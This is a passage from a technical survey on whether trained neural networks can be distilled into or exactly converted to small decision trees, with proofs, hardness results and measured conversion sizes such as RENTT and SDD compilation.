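A function that depends on only k of its inputs has a tree with at most 2ᵏ leaves, however many other inputs there are. O'Donnell and Servedio cite Friedgut's theorem that a function with low average sensitivity is close to one that depends on only a few inputs, even if the function itself uses every input. Average sensitivity is the number of single flips that change the output, averaged over all settings of the inputs. Parity on n inputs has an average sensitivity of n, and majority has about √(2n/π), so the theorem doesn't give a small tree for either.

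A low average depth is also enough. Suppose a huge exact tree makes only three tests on average, because a few long paths handle rare cases. Then at most a fifth of the inputs need more than 15 tests. Cutting the tree off at that depth and replacing each cut branch with its more common output gives a tree with at most 32,768 leaves and an error of at most 10%. This argument works for any input distribution, as long as the average depth is taken over that distribution.

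For uniform inputs, a similar cut shows that trees of moderate size are close to shallow ones. In a tree with s leaves, at most a fraction s/2ᴰ of the inputs goes deeper than D. Cutting a tree with a million leaves at depth 27 therefore changes its output on less than 1% of inputs. Similarly, *Learning and Smoothed Analysis* (2009) shows that polynomials whose terms have about log(n/ε) variables are enough to approximate a tree of polynomial size. Such a tree therefore can't closely approximate a teacher whose output depends mainly on interactions among many more variables than that.

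Another condition uses sufficient reasons, which are sets of variable values that guarantee an output. If every input has a sufficient reason with at most c variables, there is an exact tree of depth at most c². The tree repeatedly tests all the variables in a sufficient reason for output 1 that fits the answers so far. Every sufficient reason for output 0 must conflict with this one on some variable, since otherwise one input could satisfy both. Each round of at most c tests therefore covers at least one new variable from every remaining reason for output 0. Those reasons have at most c variables each, so the output is settled after c rounds.

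So if four features are always enough to justify a prediction, a tree of depth 16 suffices, even when there are thousands of features. Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, report that Blanc, Lange and Tan used classical results of this kind to bound the depth of approximate trees for arbitrary classifiers on uniform inputs. But every sufficient reason for majority includes at least 51 of the 101 variables, and every sufficient reason for parity includes all of them.

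There is also a general guarantee for the way practitioners usually build trees, from the root down. Blanc, Lange and Tan (2019), in *Top-down induction of decision trees*, analyze a method of this type. If the function has an exact tree of size s, the method builds one with error at most ε and size at most

s^(O(log(s/ε) · log(1/ε))).

They also find functions on which the algorithm builds a tree of size about s^(log s), so the loss is real. *Universal guarantees for decision tree induction via a higher-order splitting criterion* (2020) adds that the guarantee requires the function to have a small tree and the algorithm to be able to get the function's output on any input it chooses. The second requirement is a serious obstacle when learning from recorded data but not in distillation, where the teacher can label any input. The first is more restrictive, because a network may not have an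 equivalent small tree.

### Why agreement on a sample proves little

A tree with at most m leaves can copy any teacher perfectly on m distinct inputs. The tree is built by testing a variable on which some of the inputs differ, then repeating this on both branches until each leaf holds one input. Every test splits a group into two nonempty parts, so the finished tree has m − 1 tests and m leaves. This bound does not depend on the number of variables or the complexity of the teacher.

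For example, take 10,000 distinct inputs with 50 features each, labeled by a network that computes parity. A tree with 10,000 leaves can reproduce every label, but the bound for parity implies that its accuracy on a new random input exceeds 50% by less than one part in 10¹¹. O'Donnell and Servedio make the related point that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn arbitrary functions to an accuracy noticeably above 1/2.

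Held-out inputs are much better evidence. With 20,000 inputs drawn at random after the tree is finished, the measured fidelity is within about one percentage point of the true value with 95% confidence, no matter how large the tree is or how complex the teacher is. But this holds only for the distribution that produced the test inputs.

The same construction limits what lower bounds imply in practice. If only a million different inputs can occur, a tree with a million leaves can be exact on all of them, even if any tree that is exact on all 2ⁿ inputs must be exponentially large in n. This tree avoids the exponential growth, but it is still too large for a person to read.

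### Data that are not uniform

The main objection to these lower bounds, that real inputs don't look like coin flips, is partly right. For majority, the input distribution can make a large difference. Suppose that on every input in the data, at least 81 of the 101 variables agree with the outcome. If we choose nine variables at random, the chance that their majority gives the wrong answer is at most 1.4% for each input. Some fixed choice of nine therefore has an error of at most 1.4% over the whole distribution.

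The resulting tree has 252 leaves, as many as the tree with 60% fidelity on uniform inputs. On data without close votes, its fidelity is at least 98.6%. Even a tree with five variables and 20 leaves reaches almost 95%.

Bressan and colleagues study when this kind of improvement is possible for all distributions at once. They suppose that for every distribution, some tree of depth d has an error of at most 1/2 − γ, which is only slightly better than guessing if γ is small. They prove that for every distribution and every ε there is then a tree with error at most ε and depth at most

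(d / 2γ²) · log(1/(2ε)).

The number of inputs doesn't appear in this bound. In the example without close votes, one test has an error of at most 20/101, so γ is about 0.3 and the depth stays small. If close votes can occur, the best single test may beat guessing by only 1/(2n). The bound then grows with n², which is worse than testing every variable.

They illustrate the role of the boundary with a disk in the plane and trees whose tests check which side of a straight line a point is on. If the data can cluster arbitrarily close to the edge of the disk, no fixed depth is enough. If no data fall in a ring just outside the disk, a polygon whose outline fits inside the ring separates the two classes perfectly. Eight sides are enough if the ring's width is 10% of the disk's radius, and 23 are enough if it is 1%.

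Other departures from uniformity help less than they appear to. If each of the 101 inputs is independently 1 with probability 60%, always answering 1 agrees with majority about 98% of the time. But a classifier trained on such data would more likely switch its answer from 0 to 1 near the typical count of 61 ones, and O'Donnell and Servedio's extension of their inequality to biased inputs shows that such a rule still needs large trees.

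Moderate bias in the inputs barely makes parity easier to approximate. With 20 independent inputs that are each 1 only 10% of the time, a single leaf has a fidelity of 50.6%. Its fidelity reaches 83% only when that probability drops to about 1%. Strong dependence between features can help far more. For example, n income tests with different cutoffs can give only n + 1 combinations of answers, so n + 1 leaves are enough for any function of the tests.

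The lower bounds also apply when only part of the data looks uniform. If a fifth of the examples are effectively uniform, a tree with 1% overall error can have at most 5% error on that fifth, so it still needs about 6 × 10⁹ leaves to approximate the majority of 101 bits.

A tree with high fidelity can also be nearly useless when one output is rare. If a network flags one transaction in a thousand as fraud, a tree with a single leaf that never flags anything has a fidelity of 99.9%. De Colnet and Mengel call this a weak approximation. They define a strong ε-approximation as one whose error is at most ε times the probability that the teacher outputs 1. In the fraud example with ε = 10%, the tree may disagree with the network on at most one transaction in 10,000.

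They prove that meeting this stricter standard can require an exponentially larger representation. Their functions test whether an input belongs to a certain linear code, meaning that it satisfies a list of parity conditions. Very few inputs do, so the constant 0 is an excellent weak approximation. Yet every nontrivial strong approximation in d-DNNF, the circuit language that makes counting easy, is exponentially large. Decision trees are a special case of d-DNNF, so the same bound applies to them. A small neural network can check each condition with the parity construction and combine the results with one more gate.

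A favorable distribution doesn't make the answers to explanation queries reliable either, because many of these queries concern inputs outside the data. For example, when every variable is 1, changing five variables is enough to alter the output of the tree that uses nine of the 101 variables. Altering the output of the majority function, which this tree imitates with at least 98.6% fidelity, requires changing 51 variables.

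## Proofs on the cost of finding a small tree when one exists

Even when a network has a small equivalent tree, finding it by trying every possible tree is infeasible. There are about 6 × 10⁴¹ ways to build a tree with 15 tests on 100 variables. How long a faster search takes depends on the algorithm's access to the network. It may have only recorded examples of the network's output, it may be able to run the network on any input (called query access), or it may be able to read the weights.

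### PAC-distillation

Boix-Adserà defines distillation by changing one detail of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, the standard model of learning from examples, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. In PAC learning, an algorithm receives random inputs from an unknown distribution, each labeled with the value of an unknown function f from a class F. For every f in F and every input distribution, the algorithm must, with probability at least 1 − δ, return a function g from a class G with error at most ε.

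In PAC-distillation, the algorithm also receives f itself, for example as the weights of a network, but the distribution is still unknown. Distillation is never harder than learning, because the algorithm can use f to compute the labels and then run any learning method. If F and G are the same class, distillation is trivial, since the algorithm can return f unchanged.

PAC-distillations can be chained, like polynomial-size translations. Boix-Adserà suggests using this to rank model classes by interpretability. If one class can be distilled efficiently into another, he would count the first as at least as interpretable as the second, because anyone who prefers the second can convert. By this standard, trees are at least as interpretable as networks. He concedes that people may prefer one class to another even when neither can be distilled into the other.

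### Query access when the data can have any distribution

Koch, Strassle and Tan (2023), in *Properly learning decision trees with queries is NP-hard*, settled a question that had been open for decades. They prove that when a function has a tree with s leaves, where s is proportional to the number of inputs n, finding a tree with s leaves is NP-hard. This holds even if the algorithm may query the function and draw random examples from any distribution, and even if the tree it finds may have a small constant error rate.

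The proof starts from vertex cover, the problem of choosing as few vertices of a graph as possible so that every edge has a chosen endpoint. Each vertex becomes an input variable. The function is 1 when exactly two variables are 1 and an edge joins their vertices.

In any tree for this function, the variables tested on the path of the all-zero input must form a vertex cover, so a small tree contains a small cover. If an edge had neither endpoint tested on that path, the input with ones only at those two endpoints would reach the same leaf as the all-zero input, although the first should get output 1 and the second output 0.

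If the smallest cover has k vertices and the graph has m edges, every tree has at least k + m leaves, and some tree has at most k + m + mn. Because mn is so large, these bounds can't distinguish a small cover from a slightly larger one. Koch and colleagues therefore pad the function to multiply k + m by a factor of their choice without changing mn.

For example, take a graph with 100 vertices and 300 edges whose smallest cover has either 50 or 55 vertices. Without padding, the smallest tree has at most 30,350 leaves if the cover has 50 vertices, and at least 355 if it has 55, so the two ranges overlap. With a padding factor of 10,000, the upper bound becomes 3,530,000 and the lower bound 3,550,000, so we can tell from the size of the smallest tree which case holds. Telling such cases apart is NP-hard in general. A final step finds a small set of inputs that alone forces the tree to be large,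 which extends the result to trees that make errors.

The problem remains hard when the algorithm can read the network's weights. The proof still works if the algorithm receives a complete description of the function, even as a decision tree, so shrinking a given tree to its minimum size is NP-hard. Any tree converts easily into a network, so turning a network's weights into the smallest equivalent tree is NP-hard too.

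Koch, Strassle and Tan (2024), in *Superconstant inapproximability of decision tree learning*, prove that finding a decision tree within any constant factor of the smallest possible size is NP-hard, although the permitted error shrinks as the factor grows. The result therefore applies even to someone who would accept a tree twice as large as necessary to get a readable model. The proof combines several copies of a hard function, each with its own inputs, by taking the parity of their outputs. The tree sizes multiply, and so do the ratios between them. If getting within 5% of the smallest size is hard for one copy, getting within a factor of two is hard for 15 copies.

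The best known efficient guarantee is far weaker than a constant factor. Ehrenfeucht and Haussler's 1989 algorithm uses only random examples and takes time n^O(log s), but its tree can also have n^O(log s) leaves. According to the 2024 paper, nobody has improved on that size since, so a large gap remains between the proven hardness results and what algorithms achieve.

Much of the difficulty comes from requiring the output to be a tree. Koch and colleagues point to a polynomial-time query algorithm by Bshouty that handles any function with a small tree but returns a formula with three layers of gates. Other readable-looking targets can be harder to find. The survey *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) reports a proof by Feldman that no polynomial-time query algorithm can find small DNF formulas unless NP = RP, which would mean that randomized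 algorithms could solve every problem in NP efficiently.

### Query access when all inputs are equally likely

The graph function above is 1 on only 300 of its 2¹⁰⁰ inputs, so a single leaf that outputs 0 is almost always correct on uniformly random inputs. The hardness proof depends on a distribution concentrated on those 300 inputs and their close neighbors.

For uniform inputs, Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2021), in *Properly learning decision trees in almost polynomial time*, give a query algorithm that returns a tree with s leaves in time

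n² · (s/ε)^O(log((log s)/ε)),

up to logarithmic factors. If s is polynomial in n and ε is constant, this is n^O(log log n), which is only slightly more than polynomial. The network does not need to compute a small tree exactly. The error of the returned tree exceeds that of the best tree with s leaves by at most ε.

The algorithm relies on a variable's influence, the probability that giving the variable a new random value changes the output. The top-down method from 2019, which can produce trees of size s^(log s), always tests the most influential variable next. The newer algorithm tries each of the most influential variables as the root, does the same in every branch, and keeps the best tree.

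Two facts limit the number of candidate variables at each node. First, pruning a tree with s leaves until every remaining test has influence at least τ adds at most τ · log₂ s to the error. Second, if a tree with s leaves computes a function, the influences of all the function's variables add up to at most log₂ s, so at most (log₂ s)/τ variables can have influence τ or more. For a tree with 1,024 leaves and an added error of 10%, τ is 1% and the bound allows 1,000 candidates. This excludes nothing on a dataset with a few hundred features, so the advantage is proven only for inputs with many more features.

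In *Open Problem* (2022), Blanc, Lange and colleagues ask for a fully polynomial algorithm and note that none is known, even if the returned tree may be larger than s. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) still relies on the 2021 algorithm and adds a test of whether the data are close enough to uniform for the guarantee to apply. The combined procedure takes time (n/ε)^O(log(s/ε)), which is no longer nearly polynomial.

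The bottleneck in these problems is computation, since fairly little data is enough to identify a good tree. Koch and colleagues note that about s · log n random examples suffice for a tree with s leaves, but finding a tree that fits them takes time 2^O(n). The number of queries needed can also be small. *Query Complexity of Learning Axis-Aligned Partitions* (2026) considers N data points with d numeric features, labeled by an unknown tree with k leaves and k possible labels. It shows that 2^O(k) · (d + log N) queries are enough to recover every label. For small k, going from a thousand points to a million therefore adds few queries.

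### Functions of a few variables

Query access is enough if the network depends on only k of its n inputs. Suppose that n is 1,000 and k is 5.

1. Find two inputs on which the network's outputs differ, by trying random ones.
2. Change half of the variables in which they differ, and keep whichever half of the change still contains a switch in the output. After about ten such steps, one variable remains, and flipping it alone changes the output.
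3. Hold the variables found so far fixed and repeat the search for others.
4. When all five are known, run the network on their 32 combinations and record the outputs.

Boix-Adserà adapts an earlier result on query learning to show that this kind of search takes time

O(T · k log n + T · 2ᵏ log(1/δ)) + poly(2ᵏ, n),

where T is the time for one run of the network. The result is exact with probability at least 1 − δ, needs no data, and doesn't depend on the network's architecture. For the example, it takes a few hundred runs, ignoring constant factors. Learning the same function from noisy random examples is conjectured to take on the order of nᵏ steps, or 10¹⁵. The recorded outputs can be written directly as a tree.

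Boix-Adserà takes this as support for training a flexible model first and then distilling it, since training does the most computationally demanding part of the search. However, the condition is strict, because a trained network that responds even rarely to hundreds of other inputs is not a function of five variables.

### Using the activations

To handle trees that test many variables, Boix-Adserà uses the network's activations, which are the numbers its neurons output while processing an input. Let φ(x) be the list of all m activations on input x. According to the linear representation hypothesis, trained networks encode important features of the input as weighted sums of activations. He cites many studies that have found such features in several domains.

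He applies the hypothesis to the tree that the network implicitly computes. For every path S that starts at the root, whether or not it ends at a leaf, he assumes a list of weights w with Euclidean length at most τ such that

w · φ(x) = 1 if x follows S, and 0 otherwise.

For example, one such path in the hollyhock tree is "deciduous foliage, but no heart-shaped leaves". Some weighted sum of activations would have to equal 1 for exactly the plants that fit this description.

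The algorithm first searches for paths.

1. Start with the empty path, which every input follows.
2. Extend each path by one more test result in every possible way. With 100 variables, the empty path has 200 extensions.
3. Probe each extended path by fitting a weighted sum of activations, with weights of length at most τ, to the path's 0-or-1 function on random inputs. Discard the path if the fit is poor.
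4. Repeat from step 2 with the surviving paths, up to a chosen depth.

Under the assumption, every path of the hidden tree survives with high probability. Other paths may survive too, but not very many. To see why, let χ be the product of the k variables that a path tests, with inputs coded as +1 and −1. The path's function times χ averages to ±1/2ᵏ over all inputs. If the function equals w · φ and w has length at most τ, the average of χφ has length at least 1/(2ᵏτ).

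The products for different sets of variables are uncorrelated, so the squared lengths of these averages add up to at most A, the average squared length of φ. Therefore, at most 4ᵏτ²A sets of variables qualify. Each set has 2ᵏ possible combinations of test results, so there are at most 8ᵏτ²A paths of length k. Boix-Adserà's bound allows imperfect fits and is 16 times larger.

The bound does not depend on n. If τ²A is 100, at most about 52 million paths of length five can survive, out of 2.4 billion possible paths on 100 variables or 2.6 × 10¹⁴ on 1,000.

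The second phase assembles the surviving paths into a tree. For each path, the algorithm estimates the share of inputs that follow it and get output 1, minus the share that follow it and get output 0. A leaf labeled with its more common output contributes the absolute value of this difference, and these contributions add up to one less than twice the tree's fidelity. The algorithm then uses dynamic programming to build the best subtree for each path and size from smaller subtrees.

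For the hollyhock classifier on uniform inputs, the best tree with three leaves tests x₁ and then x₂. Its leaves contribute 8/16, 4/16 and 2/16, for a fidelity of 14/16. Adding a test of x₃ doesn't change the fidelity, so a method that looks one test ahead would stop there. Adding x₄ after x₃ raises the fidelity to 16/16, which makes the tree exact. Dynamic programming finds this tree because it compares whole subtrees.

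### What the theorem guarantees

The table compares the running times for a hidden tree of size s and depth r. B is the maximum length of φ(x).

| Access | Distribution | Time | Size of the returned tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random examples | any | n^O(log s) | up to n^O(log s) |
| Queries | any | 2^O(n) | s |
| Queries | uniform | about n² · (s/ε)^O(log((log s)/ε)) | s |
| Activations, with the linear assumption | any | polynomial in n, m, s, 2ʳ, 1/ε, log(1/δ), τ and B | s |
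| Activations, with the linear assumption | uniform | polynomial in n, m, s, 1/ε, log(1/δ), τ and B | s |

The factor 2ʳ is only about s for a balanced tree with s leaves, because r is then about log₂ s. But a long chain of tests has depth s − 1, which makes the factor exponential in s. On uniform inputs the factor can be removed by stopping the search at a depth of about log(s/ε), since cutting a tree off there changes few outputs, as shown earlier. Boix-Adserà leaves open whether it can also be removed for other distributions.

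The theorem is compatible with the proofs that some small networks have no small tree, because it assumes that the network computes a small tree. For the majority function on 101 inputs, s is about 4 × 10²⁹ leaves, so a running time polynomial in s is useless. The theorem is also compatible with the NP-hardness proof, because the graph function's trees have paths that test all n variables, which makes 2ʳ exponential in n, and nothing guarantees that a network's activations represent those paths.

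If the assumption fails, the algorithm can still return the best tree it can assemble, and the user can measure that tree's fidelity on new inputs. But low fidelity doesn't prove that no good tree exists, since the network may compute one without representing its paths linearly.

### Recovering trees from trained networks

Boix-Adserà tested the algorithm on networks trained to imitate random trees with 100 input variables. For each depth from two to five, he generated five trees and trained a five-layer network on each, using 100,000 random examples, or a million at depth five. He kept a set number of the best-fitting paths at each level instead of using a fixed cutoff for the probes.

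| Depth | Paths kept per level | Accuracy of the five recovered trees | Probes | Share of all possible paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | all 1.00 | 2,141 | 10.7% |
| 3 | 50 | all 1.00 | 18,341 | 1.4% |
| 4 | 50 | 0.87 to 1.00 | 28,035 | 0.04% |
| 4 | 200 | all 1.00 | 93,519 | 0.15% |
| 5 | 10 | 0.69 to 0.81 | 7,930 | 0.0003% |
| 5 | 200 | 0.94 to 1.00 | 131,617 | 0.005% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 0.97 to 1.00 | 539,362 | 0.02% |

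These results are good evidence that the assumption can hold after ordinary training, which was not obvious in advance. They are weaker evidence that the activations are needed. A tree of depth five tests at most 31 variables, and flipping any variable that matters changes the output on at least 1 in 16 uniformly random inputs. A query algorithm could therefore find those variables by running the network a modest number of times, then search for a tree that uses only those variables. All the networks had also learned from a small tree, whereas a network trained on real data may have no small tree to recover. Boix-Adserà leaves experiments beyond synthetic data to future work.

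### How much data distillation needs

Boix-Adserà also asks how many random inputs distillation takes if computing time is unlimited. He calls F perfectly distillable into G if, for every ε and δ, some algorithm meets the PAC-distillation requirement. If the possible inputs can be listed one after another, perhaps without end, then

log(1/δ)/ε

samples, rounded up, are always enough. With ε = 1% and δ = 5%, that is 300 unlabeled inputs, however complex the teacher or large the class of students. Some classes need this many, up to a constant factor.

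The proof uses larger and larger finite sets of inputs, on each of which some student matches the teacher exactly. The algorithm picks the first set that contains all N of its samples and returns the matching student. This student's error can exceed ε only if every sample missed a region with probability greater than ε, which happens with probability below (1 − ε)^N.

With n Boolean inputs, the bound drops to zero samples. Because there are finitely many inputs, a student with a small enough error on the uniform distribution has no errors. Perfect distillation is then possible only if every teacher has an equivalent student, and finding that student requires only computation. The separations prove that this condition fails for networks and trees of polynomial size.

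When no student matches the teacher, the goal of distillation is to find a student whose error is within ε of the best student's. This is called agnostic distillation, and it can require far more data, even for a trivial teacher. In Boix-Adserà's example, the teacher always outputs 0 and the inputs come in m pairs. Each student outputs 1 on exactly one input of every pair, so the best student outputs 1 on the rarer input of each pair. Finding this student requires estimating which input is rarer in each of the m pairs, and knowing the teacher does not help.

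He proves that this takes at least m/(20,000 ε²) samples for ε up to 1%. For a million pairs and ε = 1%, that is 500,000 samples. He also cites an earlier proof that for some classes no finite number of samples is enough. The problem is much milder for small trees, because agnostic distillation never needs more samples than agnostic learning, and learning trees with s leaves agnostically takes roughly (s · log n)/ε² samples.

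### Graph networks as the target

If a task has no small tree, one option is to distil into a model whose structure suits the task better. In *Towards Distillation Guarantees under Algorithmic Alignment for Combinatorial Optimization*, Le and Weber (2026) extend Boix-Adserà's method to graph neural networks, in which every vertex of a graph repeatedly updates its state using its neighbors' states. They consider algorithms in which each vertex stores one bit and updates it using a small decision tree.

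They first prove that running such a rule for a few rounds can compute a function that needs an exponentially large tree. The function takes a graph on n vertices and outputs 1 if a path of at most two edges connects vertex 1 to vertex n. On graphs whose edges all touch vertex 1 or vertex n, a tree can output 0 only after confirming that the direct edge is missing and that, for each of the n − 2 other vertices, at least one of its two edges is missing. Each leaf with output 0 therefore follows at least n − 1 tests, and at most 1/2^(n−1) of these graphs reach it.

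The correct output is 0 for a fraction ½ · (3/4)^(n−2) of inputs, so the tree needs at least (3/2)^(n−2) leaves, or about 2 × 10¹⁷ for 100 vertices. Unlike parity, this is a function people might well want to compute. It has a DNF formula with only n − 1 terms, one for the direct edge and one for each possible intermediate vertex, so a small random forest can compute it.

For distillation, Le and Weber assume that the large network's activations linearly represent the result of running the whole algorithm with the hidden rule replaced by any one of its paths. The search for paths then works much as before, but the assembly step has to build the trees for all the vertices at once. With l rounds, the running time is polynomial in sⁿ and 2^(nrl), among other quantities. This is efficient only if the numbers of vertices and rounds are fixed and the trees are shallow. Unrolling the algorithm into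 one large tree and applying Boix-Adserà's method to it could take time on the order of 2^(rˡ), which is much longer when there are many rounds.

Their experiments use six vertices, six rounds and a separate random tree for each vertex. At depth five, 2^(nrl) is 2¹⁸⁰, so they replace the exact assembly with a heuristic. The distilled models reach an accuracy of about 75% for trees of depth two, 90% for depth three, and 63% to 69% for depths four and five. The large networks reach only 88% at depth four and 79% at depth five.

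More probing helps little: at depth two, testing every candidate path gives 75.7%, while testing a fifth of them gives 75.4%. The heuristic assembly may therefore be the weak point. The linear assumption also has less support here than in Boix-Adserà's experiments. When Le and Weber limit the length of the probes' weights to 0.001, the average test error rises to four to nine times its unrestricted value. That limit is very strict, but the theorem's running time depends on short weights.

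## Measured sizes when trained models are converted exactly

Networks and forests trained on ordinary data may be far easier to convert than the functions in the proofs. Researchers have converted some of these trained models exactly and counted the nodes in the results. The counts depend on which tests the target model may use, and on whether it must match the original on every possible input or only on the inputs in a dataset.

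### Turning on/off states into tests

A ReLU neuron outputs its weighted sum if the sum is positive (the neuron is "on") and 0 otherwise ("off"). Once we know which neurons are on, the network's score is a weighted sum of the inputs. A tree can therefore test the neurons' states one after another and apply a linear rule at the end of each path.

For example, take a network with two numeric inputs, x and y, and two hidden neurons:

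h₁ = max(0, x + y − 4) and h₂ = max(0, x − y).

The network outputs 1 when its score, h₁ − h₂ − 1, is positive. The two neurons have four combinations of states, each with its own rule.

| h₁ on (x + y > 4)? | h₂ on (x > y)? | Score | Output is 1 when |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | −1 | never |
| no | yes | −x + y − 1 | never |
| yes | no | x + y − 5 | x + y > 5 |
| yes | yes | 2y − 5 | y > 2.5 |

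In the second row, x is greater than y, so the score is always negative. Written as a tree, the network looks like this.

```
x + y > 4?
├── no .................. output 0
└── yes: x > y?
    ├── no: x + y > 5?
    │   ├── no .......... output 0
    │   └── yes ......... output 1
    └── yes: y > 2.5?
        ├── no .......... output 0
        └── yes ......... output 1
```

The tree has nine nodes, two more than necessary. Without the first test, the other three would still give the right output for every input, because any input they send to output 1 has x + y > 5. The conversion copies the network's internal steps whether or not they affect the output.

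Further layers work the same way, except that a neuron's test depends on the branch. Suppose a neuron in a second hidden layer is on when h₁ + h₂ > 3. If both first-layer neurons are on, the test becomes x > 3.5. If only h₁ is on, it becomes x + y > 7.

### Why the tests weigh several inputs

The tests x + y > 4 and x > y each involve both inputs, but the decision trees in the proofs test one variable at a time. On numeric inputs, no finite tree of single-variable tests can compute even x > y. Each leaf of such a tree covers a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes. The diagonal x = y has infinitely many points, so some leaf covers two of them, (a, a) and (b, b) with a < b. Its rectangle also contains (a, b) and (b, a). The leaf gives both of these points the same output, but the correct output is 0 for the first and 1 for the second.

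A staircase of rectangles can closely approximate the boundary. For random points in a square, a tree that divides the square into 25 equal columns, with one cutoff for y in each, has 50 leaves and an error of 1%. Doubling the number of leaves halves the error, but the error never reaches zero.

With Boolean inputs, an exact tree of single-variable tests always exists, but a tree of weighted tests can be far smaller. In the parity network for 20 inputs, a hidden gate is on only if all the gates before it are on, so only 21 on/off combinations can occur. A tree with weighted tests therefore needs 41 nodes, compared with 2,097,151 for single-variable tests. But each weighted test is a threshold gate over all 20 inputs, so the tree reuses the network's neurons as tests without breaking them into simpler steps.

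### The claim that networks are decision trees

Caglar Aytekin published this kind of conversion in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (2022). According to *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025), Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass had already given an exact algorithm for fully connected ReLU classifiers in 2020, and Aytekin's account also covered convolutional and simple recurrent networks. Monke and colleagues fault the earlier work for lacking a practical implementation or for mathematical gaps, such as omitting the constants that neurons add to their sums.

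Aytekin's title, "Neural Networks are Decision Trees", is true of trees that allow tests on weighted sums of the inputs, but the conversion doesn't make the networks readable. Each hidden ReLU neuron adds a level to the tree and can double the number of branches, so a network with N of them can produce a tree with up to 2ᴺ leaves. That is 4,096 for 12 neurons and about 8 × 10²⁸ for 96.

Other components also add branches. If a neuron's response has three linear pieces instead of two, 12 neurons allow 531,441 combinations. Smooth responses such as the S-shaped tanh can only be approximated with linear pieces, and a closer fit takes more pieces. A recurrent network needs a new set of levels for each time step. In an image network, picking the largest of four neighboring values takes up to six pairwise comparisons.

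Many combinations are impossible, though, when the network has few inputs. With two inputs, each first-layer neuron switches along a straight line, and eight lines divide a plane into at most 37 regions, so at most 37 of the 256 combinations of eight neurons can occur. This limit weakens as the number of inputs grows, and with eight inputs all 256 can occur.

### Building only the branches that data reach

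Monke and colleagues avoid most of the exponential growth with an algorithm called RENTT (Runtime Efficient Network to Tree Transformation). It runs a dataset through the network, records which combinations of states occur, and builds only the branches that at least one data point follows. They applied it to two simple formulas and seven standard datasets.

| Data | Inputs | Data points | Hidden neurons | Nodes in the tree |
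|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula y = \|x\| | 1 | generated | 8 + 4 | 39 |
| Linear formula | 3 | generated | 8 + 4 | 48 |
| Wine quality | 13 | 178 | 8 + 4 | 68 |
| Iris species | 4 | 150 | 8 + 4 | 114 |
| California house prices | 8 | 20,640 | 8 + 4 | 159 |
| Diabetes diagnosis | 8 | 768 | 8 + 4 | 169 |
| Diabetes progression | 10 | 442 | 8 + 4 | 201 |
| Car evaluation | 6 | 1,728 | 8 + 4 | 398 |
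| Forest cover type | 54 | 581,012 | 64 + 32 | 7,638,684 |

A full tree for 12 neurons would have 8,191 nodes, so even the largest tree for the small networks has only about 5% of the maximum. But the trees are still larger than their functions require, because the conversion carries over structure from the network. The absolute value |x| needs only one test and two linear rules, but its converted tree has 39 nodes, and the tree for the linear formula, which needs no test, has 48.

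The tree for forest cover is far larger, with about 13 nodes for every data point, although the network has fewer than 6,000 weights and constants. The tree is too big for anyone to read, and it takes up far more space than the original network.

RENTT scales much better than the algorithm of Nguyen and colleagues. Monke and colleagues ran both on three of the small classification datasets, using a workstation with 96 GB of memory, and fitted curves to the results. By these fits, doubling the number of hidden neurons multiplies RENTT's running time by less than three and the older algorithm's by about half a million. Memory use grows less than fourfold for RENTT and about 400-fold for the older algorithm.

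RENTT would need an estimated 3 to 30 minutes and 31 to 630 GB of memory to convert a network with 10,000 hidden neurons. These figures are extrapolated from much smaller networks, and the three datasets have at most 1,728 data points each. Each data point follows a single path, so none of these datasets can produce more than 1,728 leaves, however many neurons the network has. The slow growth is therefore partly due to the small datasets. With hundreds of thousands of data points, converting a network with 96 neurons already produced millions of nodes.

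Because of the same shortcut, RENTT guarantees 100% fidelity on a list of known inputs, but not equivalence to the network on all inputs. The tree and the network have identical accuracy on every dataset in the table, for example 92% on wine quality and 88% on forest cover. But Monke and colleagues kept the branches for both the training and the test data, so the match doesn't show how often a new input would need a missing branch. When an input does need one, the software has to build it from the network's weights, which means keeping the network. Monke and colleagues note that removing only the impossible branches would make the tree exact everywhere, but would take much more time and memory.

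Monke and colleagues also concede that the trees are too complex to understand directly. They use the linear rule at each leaf to measure how much each input contributes to the score. For the formula y = 4x₁ + x₂ + 0.001x₃, the method recovers the weight of 4 for x₁. The tree isn't needed to explain a single prediction, since one can get the same rule by running the network on the input, noting which neurons are on, and multiplying out the weights.

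### Compiling networks into decision diagrams

A small network with Boolean inputs can be converted exactly for all inputs. Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, compiled networks that classify handwritten digits. Like the perceptrons in the proofs, these networks consist of threshold gates, and their weights can have any size.

The method starts with single neurons. One of their examples outputs 1 when

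1.15·A + 0.95·B − 1.05·C ≥ 0.52.

Checking all eight input combinations confirms that this is equivalent to A + B − C ≥ 1. When the weights are whole numbers, an ordered decision diagram that tracks the running sum needs at most on the order of n·W nodes, where n is the number of inputs and W is the total size of the weights and threshold.

Keeping one more decimal digit of each weight makes W about ten times larger. Shi and colleagues measured the effect on a single neuron that distinguishes images of 0 and 1 from their 256 pixels. The neuron was right on about 97.8% of test images with one digit of precision and 98.6% with two, so rounding its weights reduced accuracy very little. But the diagrams grew exponentially with the number of digits, and at five digits all ten attempts to compile the neuron exactly ran out of memory.

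To compile a whole network, they connect the neurons' circuits and combine them, gate by gate, into a sentential decision diagram (SDD). An SDD is related to the ordered diagram, but it can branch on whole conditions instead of single variables, and it still makes counting easy. Combining two SDDs takes time proportional to the product of their sizes, but a long series of combinations can make the result grow exponentially.

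The networks classify black-and-white images of 16 × 16 pixels. A 3 × 3 filter moves across the image in steps of two pixels, producing a 7 × 7 grid. A 2 × 2 filter reduces this to a 3 × 3 grid, and one final neuron combines the nine values. If each layer has a single filter, as this description suggests, each network has 59 neurons but only 25 different weights and constants. Shi and colleagues trained the networks with smooth neurons and then replaced these with threshold gates, so the diagrams are equivalent to the modified networks, not the originally trained ones.

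| Task | Test accuracy | Nodes in the SDD |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 98.74% | 5,900 |
| 1 or 2, first network | 98.18% | 1,298 |
| 1 or 2, second network | 96.93% | 203 |

These sizes are tiny compared with the 2²⁵⁶ possible images. The architecture probably helps keep them small, because each of the nine intermediate results depends on a block of only 25 pixels, and neighboring blocks barely overlap.

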